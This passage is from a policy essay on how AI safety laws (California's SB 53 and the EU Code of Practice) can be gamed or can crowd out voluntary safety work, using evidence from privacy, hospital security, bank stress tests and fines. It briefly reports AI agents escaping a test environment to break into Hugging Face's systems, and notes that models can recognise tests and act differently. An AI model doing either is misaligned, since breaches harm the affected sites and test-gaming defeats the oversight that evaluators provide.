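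In distillation, for example, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The law firm Cravath (2026) notes that this can produce powerful abilities with a fraction of the operations. It adds that many developers now save computing power with designs that send each input through only a small part of the model. Developers would do both without any law because computing power is expensive, so a capable model below the threshold isn't evidence that its developer was trying to avoid regulation.

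In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed evidence that the computing power used to train a model is a weak guide to its ability. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that some of these models had advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

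McCandlish confirmed that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Without the later stages, the figure could have been misleading, because SB 53 counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Most of the year's Claude models therefore seem to fall outside California's definition of a frontier model.

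Anthropic itself is still covered. A company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, one model above the line, and "most" implies that at least one Claude model is. But nearly all the duties attach to frontier models, so for a model below the line Anthropic

- doesn't have to publish a transparency report;
- doesn't have to apply its safety framework, or include the model in its summaries of risk from internal use;
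- is "encouraged, but not required" to report a critical safety incident.

The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk probably doesn't cover claims about a smaller model either, because the law defines catastrophic risk as a risk from frontier models. A voluntary safety report on a smaller model therefore has less legal force behind it than a compulsory report on a larger one.

The rule on later training stops developers from avoiding the threshold by training a model to just below it and finishing the training afterwards. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations on a base model and then adds 10²⁵ for each new version. The third new version reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and counts as a frontier model, even though the update was small. The law doesn't mention distillation. If the developer instead distils the second new version into a fresh model, the count arguably restarts from zero,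 because the fresh model is not a modification of the old one.

### Did Anthropic publish safety documents anyway?

Anthropic hasn't identified the models below the line, so matching models to documents is partly guesswork. Vladimir_Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably among them and that the larger Mythos and Fable models probably aren't. Claude Sonnet 5 is also a likely candidate, since Anthropic sells it as a cheaper model that performs close to Opus 4.8.

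Anthropic published system cards, its name for detailed safety reports, for both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the Opus card covered sabotage, deception, catastrophic risks and testing by outsiders, but thought Anthropic's process for judging such risks was breaking down. Anthropic released the Sonnet card with the model in June, according to its *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026). METR also reviewed a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on a broader Anthropic risk report from February, METR says it received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

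If these models are below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the state required none of the work Anthropic did. Anthropic probably did some of it to comply with European rules, because a model can be well under California's threshold and still exceed Europe's, which is 10²⁵. The evidence also comes from only one company, which has built much of its reputation on safety and already had the staff and procedures for writing such reports.

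Other evidence suggests that Anthropic wasn't aiming for the threshold. A company that trains up to a legal limit would probably stop just short of it, much as Indian companies clustered at 2 percent. Anthropic wrote that in many cases its models "used considerably less". Since June it has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers, according to IT之家, and McCandlish expects that threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

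Other developers are probably more tempted to keep a model under the line. Anthropic gains little by doing so, because its larger models already require it to have a framework. A company with no model above the line has none of the law's duties, and would take on all of them with the first model that crossed it.

Outsiders would struggle to catch a company that undercounted its training compute. Developers generally keep their training figures secret, and even careful estimates can be far off. Vladimir_Nesov estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly three times the threshold, and revised this only after Anthropic's disclosure. By contrast, anyone with a portable instrument could check a car's official emissions on the road. The California Department of Technology must review the definition every year, starting with a report due by 1 January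 2027, and must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. It can only recommend changes, so changing the definition would take a new law.

### Better thresholds and their limits

A lower compute threshold would bring more models under SB 53, but it would need another revision as training became more efficient. Michigan's proposed law would use spending instead, covering any company that spends at least $100 million a year if one of its models cost at least $5 million, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Auditors already know how to check spending, and a company can't avoid the law by dividing its work among several cheaper models, although it might move some costs to a partner.

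Lowering the compute threshold also doesn't help if another condition in the law excludes the case. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. McCandlish blames reliance on the 10²⁶ compute threshold. But three of the law's four kinds of critical incident also require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the fourth requires a model to deceive its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An attack that involved none of these would not have had to be reported at any compute threshold.

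Measuring ability more directly creates a different problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan objects that this misses what models learn in the second stage, reinforcement learning, where they practise tasks and receive rewards. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability and GPT-4.5 scored 137.

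Kaplan adds that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without making the model any weaker. A limit on loss alone would also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. In the two-task model, the limit would shift effort to work that is unmeasured and more dangerous. Kaplan instead proposes tracking loss together with a finished model's abilities, its capacity to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. As with the bank rules, a developer would find it harder to game several measures that fail in different ways than a single one.

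### Which duties in the Code can developers game?

Companies can game flexible rules as well as fixed ones. European carmakers gamed a fixed emissions test, and German banks gamed a rule that let them design their own risk models. A rule's flexibility matters less than whether the company can predict the test and whether anyone else can check the result.

The duty on evaluation is probably the hardest one in the Code of Practice to game. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods, include open-ended testing that looks for unexpected behaviour, and try as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. A developer can't meet these requirements just by training its model to pass a known list of questions. But its own staff may do much of the testing, and they can still look less hard where they expect bad results.

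The duty to proceed only when risks are acceptable is open-ended in a less useful way, because each signatory writes its own criteria. Like a bank, a signatory can choose a measure it expects to pass, and it may feel pressure to judge a new model just below its own danger threshold. The exemption from outside evaluation, which covers models about as safe as an earlier one, has a similar weakness because the signatory makes the comparison first. Both provisions depend on the AI Office being willing to challenge the signatory's reasoning.

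Deadlines and document requirements are easy to check but also easy to satisfy on paper. The Code gives signatories between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm, but that period starts only when the developer knows the incident is connected to its model, so a company that investigates slowly can still meet every deadline. A developer could also use distillation to stay under the 10²⁵ threshold, although the Commission can designate smaller models, a safeguard that SB 53 lacks.

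Outside testing would check these duties the way road tests checked car emissions. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They would verify its safety practices and report incidents, but the arrangement is voluntary. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can make such testing compulsory, either by evaluating a model itself or by appointing independent experts. Testers would still have to disguise their work better than the old emissions laboratories did, because an AI model can learn to recognise a test and behave differently during it, even if no engineer intended that.

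## What privacy and security rules do to the people who do the work

In the two-task model, a rule reduces unmeasured work because the same engineers do both the measured and the unmeasured work. A company could hire more engineers, but people who can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities are scarce, so a new reporting duty may take up time they would have spent on research. A rule can also give safety staff more influence. A team that was short of money or computing power can tell managers that the law requires its work, and a manager who used to ignore its warnings may have to answer them in writing.

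Suppose a developer has 50 safety specialists, all doing work that no law requires, and a new rule creates work for 10 people. If the developer moves 10 of its specialists to the new work, its safety effort beyond compliance falls by a fifth. If it hires 10 compliance staff instead, that effort stays the same. If the rule also leads managers to fund another 5 researchers, the effort rises by a tenth. The developer could file the same documents in all three cases.

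Privacy and data-security laws have applied to companies for much longer than AI laws have, and researchers have interviewed many of the people who carry them out.

### Consent banners and compliance on paper

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. When a company relies on people's consent to use their personal data, the regulation requires that the consent be given freely and through a clear action. Most Europeans know the rule from the banners that ask them to accept tracking.

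Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, examined the banners on 680 of the 10,000 most visited websites in the UK. All 680 used one of five popular consent tools, which specialist companies supply to website owners. The researchers checked three conditions in September 2019:

- Visitors had to consent through an action such as clicking a button. About a third of the sites counted something else as consent, such as scrolling or just visiting the page.
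- Rejecting all tracking had to take no more clicks than accepting it. Only 12.6 percent of sites passed.
- The site could not tick optional boxes in advance, but 56.2 percent did.

Only 11.8 percent of sites met all three conditions. The true compliance rate was probably lower, because the researchers did not check the law's other requirements. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of research on the regulation, describes a similar result. In a manual inspection of 300 news sites, 297 used designs that steered visitors when asking for consent.

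Website operators had a reason to do this. In a field experiment with 40 people in the United States, Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the reject button from the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. Operators that earned money from tracking would have lost some of it by complying fully, and because so many sites were in breach, each operator could hope that regulators would pursue others first.

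These figures show that some companies failed to reach the legal minimum. They don't show that companies already doing more than the minimum cut back, or that the GDPR achieved nothing. Nouwens and colleagues cite an evaluation of 2,000 busy websites in which consent tools reduced tracking, although 90 percent of the sites still used cookies that could identify a visitor. But many companies clearly adopted the visible part of a legal duty without the part that protects people.

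The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed a theory of how this happens, mainly from American employment law. It has four steps:

1. Lawmakers ban something in broad terms, such as discrimination, without specifying what an employer must do to comply.
2. Employers respond with visible structures, such as a written policy and a complaints office.
3. Managers and their advisers come to treat the structures as compliance, and other companies copy them.
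4. Judges and regulators accept the structures as evidence that a company obeyed the law, without examining whether they work.

Companies end up largely defining the law that was supposed to constrain them. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity" because the law's meaning comes from inside the organisations it regulates.

Waldman (2020) argues in *Privacy Law's False Promise* that the same thing is happening to privacy law. Waldman interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at companies that sell compliance products, and also drew on product demonstrations and industry literature. The study found training sessions, audits and paper trails that companies and others mistook for real adherence to the law. In Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019), privacy professionals described a box-ticking approach, but a critic of Waldman's argument called it "a false conclusion" that privacy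 assessments don't work.

Waldman does not blame the staff. A review on the legal website Jotwell of Waldman's later book describes companies that hired well-trained people who cared about privacy, but limited their influence and redirected their work to serve corporate data collection. In an interview on the blog TeachPrivacy, Waldman said that companies also get these employees used to routines that seem protective but aren't.

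Interviews are good for learning how this process works, but they can't easily measure how much useful work it displaces, because that depends on what the same people would have done without the law. For example, a company that set up its privacy team only because of the GDPR had no voluntary privacy work for the paperwork to crowd out.

### Security spending in American hospitals

Research on hospitals comes closer to measuring results. *Proactive versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) compares investments that organisations made before a security failure with those they made in response to one. *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* (Johnson, 2013) gives the sample as 2,386 US hospitals over five years. Early investments were associated with lower failure rates and were more cost-effective once the researchers counted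 the costs of breaches and security programmes.

Kwon and Johnson also found that outside pressure weakened the link between early investment and better security. They concluded that voluntary investments do more good than involuntary ones. If so, a loss of security may not show up in spending figures. Suppose $1 million of voluntary spending prevents four breaches and $1 million of compulsory spending prevents three. A rule that replaces the voluntary spending with compulsory spending leaves the budget unchanged but results in one more breach.

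One explanation is that a hospital choosing for itself will fix its worst weakness first, while a hospital under pressure buys whatever the regulator will recognise. Another is that hospitals that invest early and voluntarily are better managed and would get more from any investment. If the second explanation is right, the rule would look worse than it was. Compulsory investments may also have prevented many breaches, even if fewer per dollar.

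Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), who also studied American hospitals, argue that the benefit a hospital gets from its security investments depends on whether it adopts them in substance or only symbolically. Adoption is symbolic when, for example, a hospital buys monitoring software to satisfy an auditor but assigns nobody to read the alerts.

### Where privacy officers gained authority

Law can also help the specialists inside a company. Bamberger and Mulligan (2013), in *Privacy in Europe*, interviewed corporate privacy officers, regulators and lawyers in Germany, France and Spain, and compared them with earlier interviews in the United States. A later book added the UK, and Bamberger and Mulligan told the law professor Daniel Solove that the whole project included more than 100 interviews.

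Bamberger and Mulligan chose the privacy officers by asking experts which people and companies led the field. They acknowledge that the results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary companies. But leading companies are the ones doing the extra work that a legal minimum might crowd out.

| Country | Rules and regulators | Privacy officers at leading companies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A broad ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices, with an active regulator | Senior, with a role in company strategy |
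| Germany | A comprehensive law that companies still had to interpret, with regulators who mostly advised | Senior, with a role in company strategy |
| France | Detailed registration requirements and guidance | Lower-ranking, with little say in what privacy meant |
| Spain | Formal requirements backed by public sanctions | Focused on compliance and government relations |
| United Kingdom | More reliance on self-regulation | From lower levels of management |

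Many large companies in the United States put more senior people in charge of privacy even though the statutes changed little. A 1994 study of seven American companies found mid-level managers handling privacy with little guidance, one of whom admitted, "we just try something". By 2012, many large companies had a chief privacy officer, often in senior management. The officers described the law as a minimum to build on. They spent much of their time working out what customers would expect from new products that no specific rule covered.

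Bamberger and Mulligan think open-ended duties helped to create these jobs. When a duty is broad, a regulator or campaign group may object to how a company interprets it, so the company needs someone who can foresee the objection and has enough authority to change the product, rather than someone to fill in forms the regulator has specified. Officers in France and Spain often said that full compliance was impossible, while German officers were confident they could achieve it. A French officer who had worked in all four countries suggested that by compliance the Germans meant having a good process, whereas the others meant satisfying every formality.

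The pattern has exceptions, and the five countries differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one difference. Research that Bamberger and Mulligan cite groups Britain with Germany for its reliance on self-regulation, yet British privacy officers had less authority than German ones. Spain's regulator was active, but it used its sanctions to stress formal requirements. German privacy officers also had allies in the works councils, which represent employees and have strong powers under German law.

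German law had long required many companies to appoint an independent data protection officer with access to management. But officers told Mulligan and Bamberger that the job had become powerful only in recent years. *Why Are German and U.S. Practices so Similar* attributes the change to higher fines, laws that made companies disclose data breaches, and the bad publicity that both brought. Publicity gave consumer groups and works councils something to use against a company, and gave the officer an argument for a larger budget.

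A scandal can have the same effect without a change in the law, as happened at Yahoo. In 2004, the company gave the Chinese authorities information that identified the journalist Shi Tao, who went to prison. Politicians and human rights groups condemned Yahoo. Bamberger and Mulligan told Solove that the company then gave its privacy staff more power and resources, and that several years later it fought the US National Security Agency's demands for customer data in a secret court.

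In Edelman's theory, vague law leads to symbolic compliance, while Bamberger and Mulligan credit vague law with strengthening privacy officers. Both could be right, because a vague law lets companies propose what compliance means, and the result depends on whether anyone with power rejects a poor proposal. The research also differs in focus, since Bamberger and Mulligan studied how leading companies organise privacy work, while Waldman was more concerned with whether that work protects customers. A company can have a senior privacy officer and still sell a product that collects far more data than it needs.

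### Hiring for the banks' stress tests

Bank stress tests show more precisely which specialists a rule leads companies to hire. Since 2011, the US Federal Reserve has regularly tested whether the largest banks would have enough capital to survive a severe recession. For most of the first decade, it also judged their internal risk management and could block planned dividends at banks that did badly.

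*Bank Stress Testing, Human Capital Investment and Risk Management* (Schneider, Strahan and Yang, 2023) used online job advertisements to track what staff 38 stress-tested banks were looking for between 2010 and 2021. The largest banks faced every test, but others entered or left the programme, so the researchers could compare the same bank in years with and without an upcoming test while allowing for trends that affected all the banks.

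On average, 1.2 percent of a bank's advertisements were for risk jobs that mentioned stress testing, and 7.9 percent were for other risk jobs. When a bank expected a test the next year, the share for stress-test jobs rose by 0.29 percentage points, or about a quarter. The increase was mostly in jobs that required an advanced degree or strong quantitative skills. Banks also advertised more of these jobs after doing badly on the Federal Reserve's review. Advertisements for other risk jobs did not change significantly in either case.

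This is some evidence against diversion. If stress-test recruitment had replaced other recruitment, the second group of advertisements should have fallen. In the two-task model, *k* would be close to zero. But the advertisements don't show whether banks moved existing staff from other risk work to the tests, which may be easier than hiring.

The new specialists seem to have made banks less vulnerable to a crisis, as well as producing documents. Schneider and colleagues estimated how much of its stock market value each bank would lose in a general crisis. When a bank's share of stress-test job advertisements was one standard deviation higher, this expected loss was 0.74 percentage points lower, a modest difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. Only the highly skilled jobs had this effect. Banks that expected to do badly might have hired more specialists, but that would have made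 hiring look less useful than it was.

Schneider, Strahan and Yang became less enthusiastic about stress tests over time. In 2023 they wrote that the tests had modernised risk management. In the final version, published under the same title (2025), they emphasised that the tests had no effect on demand for the more than 90 percent of risk jobs that weren't linked to passing them, so the rule had increased effort only on the task the regulator examined.

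The demand didn't last, either. Tested banks advertised fewer stress-test jobs after 2017, when new leadership took over bank supervision at the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve later stopped publishing its judgments of the banks' risk management, and those judgments had prompted much of the hiring.

Regulation also increases the demand for specialists outside the regulated companies. The Federal Reserve and consulting firms also advertised for stress-test experts, and the Federal Reserve's demand rose and fell about a year before the banks' demand did. If the supply of experts can't grow quickly, some of the people regulators and auditors hire would otherwise have worked on safety inside a company.

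### Day-care fines and the motivation to do more

In the examples so far, the specialists had less time or more power, but they wanted to do good work as much as before. A rule might also change how much they want to. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which provides the best-known evidence, studied parents collecting their children from 10 private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel.

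For four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six randomly chosen centres then began fining parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving more than 10 minutes late. The other four had no fine. At the start of week 17, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation. The table shows the average number of late arrivals per centre each week, calculated from each centre's published figures.

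| Period | Six centres with a fine | Four centres without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and did not fall after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and couldn't rule out either. Parents may have felt guilty about imposing on a teacher who stayed late as a favour, and stopped feeling guilty when they could pay. This is motivation crowding, in which a penalty or payment weakens someone's own reasons for behaving well. Or parents may have learned from the fine how the centre would punish lateness. Before the fine, parents who were often late might have feared that the centre would expel their child. The fine led them to think that $2.70 was the worst that would happen, and its removal gave them no reason to fear anything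 worse.

A better-designed fine can have the opposite effect. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) describes how Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris, began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. Late arrivals fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had involved parents in designing the scheme and explained how lateness affected the staff. The fines rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Deschamps and Pénin think these features preserved the parents' sense of duty, although comparing one year with the next can't show which feature mattered or rule out other causes.

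A company is not much like a guilty parent, because although its managers may have moral reasons for safety work, they also have lawyers and accountants who routinely treat a fine as a cost. The second explanation applies more easily to companies, since they also learn from penalties. A developer that didn't know what would happen if it broke a safety promise might conclude from SB 53 that it risked only a small fine.

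Yet small fines led the American paper mills to cut their pollution, probably because the fines made them expect a tougher regulator. The parents in Haifa seem to have taken their fine as a sign that the centre was lenient. A small penalty can therefore raise or lower effort, depending on how severe a punishment people feared before it was introduced.

Safety researchers may be more like the parents than their employers are, since many researchers chose the work because they think it matters. But AI laws affect researchers by changing what employers ask them to do and why, not by fining them for doing too little research. A tester who used to ask whether a model could hurt someone might start asking whether the report will satisfy the AI Office. Equally, a tester whose employer had treated the work as a hobby might be glad that lawmakers take it seriously.

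Gneezy and Rustichini also describe an experiment that is closer to paid work. They paid everyone 60 shekels to take part and asked them to answer 50 questions from an intelligence test. Some people were also promised 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. Those promised 0.1 shekels did worse than everyone else, including those promised nothing extra. This suggests a developer should be wary of attaching small bonuses to compliance tasks. But a short test among strangers is a poor guide to how professionals with colleagues, careers and a reputation in their field would respond.

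### What this means for AI safety teams

The drafters of the Code of Practice tried to give safety staff resources and authority directly. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out the three measures in Commitment 8, which covers who at a company is responsible for systemic risk:

- Measure 8.1 requires the company to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The company must describe the arrangement in its safety framework.
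- Measure 8.2 requires appropriate resources for the people with these responsibilities, including staff, money, information and computing power.
- Measure 8.3 requires the company to promote a healthy risk culture, in which these people take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk.

Measure 8.2 mentions computing power, which safety researchers need for experiments and have to compete for with product teams. This gives them an argument that they would not have under the Act alone. But the measure only protects resources for people who manage systemic risk under the Code. A researcher who studies how deception arises in models might not have that responsibility, and the company could then cut that researcher's budget without breaching the measure.

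Commitment 8 resembles the old German requirement to appoint a data protection officer. A company can fill all four roles and still give the people in them little influence. The German officers gained a strong position only after companies faced fines and public disclosure of failures. The AI Office can now impose fines, but developers report serious incidents only to the authorities, while breach laws often require a company to tell the people affected. Failures that the public never hears about do less to strengthen a safety officer's position.

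Much will depend on what the AI Office asks. A developer can delegate the work to junior compliance staff if the office only checks that a framework has every required heading. But if it asks why the developer judged a particular risk acceptable, someone who understands the model has to answer, and managers have a reason to listen to that person before release. The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about what they changed after recent incidents are closer to asking for reasons than to checking headings.

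Even good questions take up the time of scarce specialists, and the burden is heavier for smaller teams. Work that requires 10 people would occupy a fifth of a team of 50 but only 2 percent of a team of 500. Developers can probably use their own models to draft much of the text, which would help smaller teams, but someone still has to decide whether the tests were adequate and sign the conclusions.

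The bank stress tests suggest that developers will hire more people to evaluate models and write risk reports, and that research unrelated to those duties will gain little. They don't suggest that this research will shrink, but it might, because people who know how to look for deception in a frontier model are harder to find than the risk analysts banks needed.

To measure diversion at a developer, researchers would need to know how safety staff divided their time before and after August 2025, when the EU duties began, and how much computing power went to research that no regulator had asked for. A count of safety staff isn't enough, because a company could keep 50 people called researchers while 10 of them wrote reports. Job advertisements would help separate evaluation jobs from research jobs, as they did for banks, but they would miss people who changed tasks without changing jobs. The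 AI Office is well placed to ask for the internal figures, since it can't judge whether a company's resources are "appropriate" under Measure 8.2 without knowing what they are.

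## Legal risk in promising more and legal protection in doing the minimum

Safety staff also help write their company's public promises, and SB 53 makes the promises in a large developer's safety framework legally enforceable.

Suppose three developers write frameworks under such a law, and a difficult year then reduces the safety work that two of them do.

| Developer | Effort promised | Effort in a normal year | Effort in a difficult year | Breaks the law? |
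|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 9 | Yes, in the difficult year |
| B | 5 | 10 | 9 | No |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | No |

Even in the difficult year, A does almost twice as much as C, but A is the only one the state can fine. A's lawyers would advise it to copy B's promise. The public would lose nothing at first, because B works as hard as A. But a published promise lets outsiders notice when effort falls, and safety staff can cite it when managers want to release a model early. Once A promises only 5, it can gradually cut its safety work to C's level without having to explain why.

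Frameworks already differ in ways that would expose some developers to more legal risk than others. The differences listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) include how large a buffer a developer leaves between its test results and its danger threshold, and whether it commits to deleting a dangerous model's weights or only to pausing development.

Enforcement also makes a promise worth more, because outsiders have better reason to believe it. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the law would make developers answer for their commitments "or face monetary penalties". It later wrote that companies could no longer quietly abandon such commitments. A developer will promise more under the law only if the extra trust is worth more to it than the extra legal risk. Some of the promises that developers stop making will be ones they never meant to keep, and losing those does little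 harm.

### Privacy policies as a precedent

American privacy law has worked this way for more than 25 years. No general federal law specifies what a privacy policy must contain, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a ban on deceptive business practices, treats a company's violation of its own policy as deception. Its first internet privacy case, in 1998, was against GeoCities, a web-hosting service that had misled its members about what it did with their personal information.

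The FTC's 2015 case against Nomi Technologies shows the problem with this approach. Nomi tracked shoppers through signals from their phones, and no law required it to let them opt out. Its privacy policy promised that they could opt out on its website or in any shop that used the technology. The website opt-out worked, but the shops didn't offer one. The FTC voted 3 to 2 to charge Nomi with deception. Maureen Ohlhausen, one of the dissenting commissioners, objected that Nomi had tried to do more than the law required, and that punishing it would encourage other companies to do the bare minimum.

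The majority thought the false promise mattered to shoppers who wanted to avoid tracking. The settlement required Nomi to stop misdescribing the choices people had, but not to offer an opt-out in shops, so Nomi could comply by deleting the promise.

A company can't avoid the FTC by promising nothing, though. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) describes how the agency began by enforcing companies' broken promises and gradually developed broader standards, partly through its separate power over unfair practices. Since 2004, California has also required commercial websites that collect Californians' personal information to post a privacy policy and follow it, so those websites can't choose to have no policy. SB 53 similarly requires the AI developers it covers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

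If legal risk makes companies vaguer, their policies should become less specific as that risk grows. Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues (2020), in *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR*, compared more than 6,000 English-language privacy policies from before and after the GDPR took effect. The policies became longer and covered more of what companies did with data. Contrary to the prediction, they also became more specific on average. But many still missed important legal requirements, and some covered more subjects only by describing them less precisely.

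Less encouragingly, Wagner (2022) found in *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* that policies from 1996 to 2021 showed growing data sharing with unnamed third parties and gave little specific information about security measures. A company that names its partners or describes its security gives a regulator specific claims to check.

The difference between the GDPR and the FTC's approach may explain part of this. The GDPR lists what a company must tell people, so leaving something out can itself be a violation. The FTC's deception cases mainly penalize companies for statements that turn out to be false, and a vague statement is harder to prove false. Like the GDPR, SB 53 lists required topics, but it lets the developer decide most of what its framework says about them.

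### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has two frameworks for severe risks. It wrote the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) voluntarily. In May 2026 it added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework that the EU's Code of Practice requires of it.

| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
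|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Thresholds | "High" and "Critical" | Three tiers, except for manipulation |
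| Safeguards | Must meet a High standard before release, and a Critical standard even during development | "Appropriate" measures that reduce risk to an acceptable level |
| Pause | Halt development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No release above acceptable risk; no explicit halt to development |
| Outside review | OpenAI will use outside testers if it thinks a release warrants them and they are available | OpenAI "may" consult outside experts |
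| Competitors | OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones | No such clause |

For biological and chemical weapons, tiers 2 and 3 of OpenAI's legal document repeat the voluntary document's definitions of High and Critical almost word for word. But the voluntary document requires a halt when a model reaches Critical, while the legal one has OpenAI make an overall judgment about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, taking account of the tier and the safeguards.

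The legal document is broader in other respects. It covers smaller disasters and more kinds of risk, and it has procedures for reporting incidents and for reviewing model reports every six months. In it, OpenAI also promises to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. Most of this follows what SB 53 and the Code require. The voluntary document also has a loophole that the legal one lacks, the clause on competitors. OpenAI could use that clause only if it announced the change publicly, judged that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and kept its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

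A dispute in February 2026 shows why a company's lawyers might prefer the general wording. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and classified it as High for cybersecurity, its first model to reach that level. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which Gallagher wrote for the watchdog group the Midas Project, argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also act on their own for long periods.

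The text slightly supports OpenAI's position because its description of the risk mentions long-range autonomy, but the list of required safeguards beside it does not include that condition. The same dispute could hardly arise under the Frontier Governance Framework, because it does not tie a particular safeguard to any tier.

OpenAI published the legal document three months later. The timing may be a coincidence, since there were other possible reasons to publish. The AI Office was about to gain its enforcement powers, and the Preparedness Framework leaves out harmful manipulation, which the Code requires signatories to assess. OpenAI (2026) wrote on publication that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

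### A voluntary pause at OpenAI

OpenAI soon had to decide whether to honour the part of its voluntary framework that had no legal counterpart. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. As the framework required, it slowed development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

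Later that month the company disclosed that it had paused training for two weeks, its first pause in any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. New monitoring would add about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covered, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold.

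This is good evidence that a voluntary promise can still change what a company does after it has written a separate document for regulators, though the promise may not have been the only cause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites the incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, which would have pressured any developer to slow down.

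The pause also shows how much discretion the clause gives OpenAI. The clause calls for a halt to "further development", but only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decides when it has done so. If the clause had been in the legal document, California's Attorney General could have asked whether pausing some activities was enough. A company that expects that question has a reason to keep the clause out of that document, even if it intends to pause.

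OpenAI is rewriting its voluntary Preparedness Framework. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI is working on a framework for this. California could enforce such a rule directly if OpenAI wrote it into the Frontier Governance Framework, but probably not if OpenAI wrote it only into the Preparedness Framework.

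### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic made the same split earlier. On 19 December 2025 it became the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It put those details in a new Frontier Compliance Framework and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

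Gallagher calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" because it defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. But it covers more subjects than the voluntary policy. According to Anthropic (2026), it deals with cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological threats, and harmful manipulation, none of which has a threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy. It also describes how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents.

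The voluntary policy has more detail about what Anthropic will do. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), compares with the compliance framework as follows:

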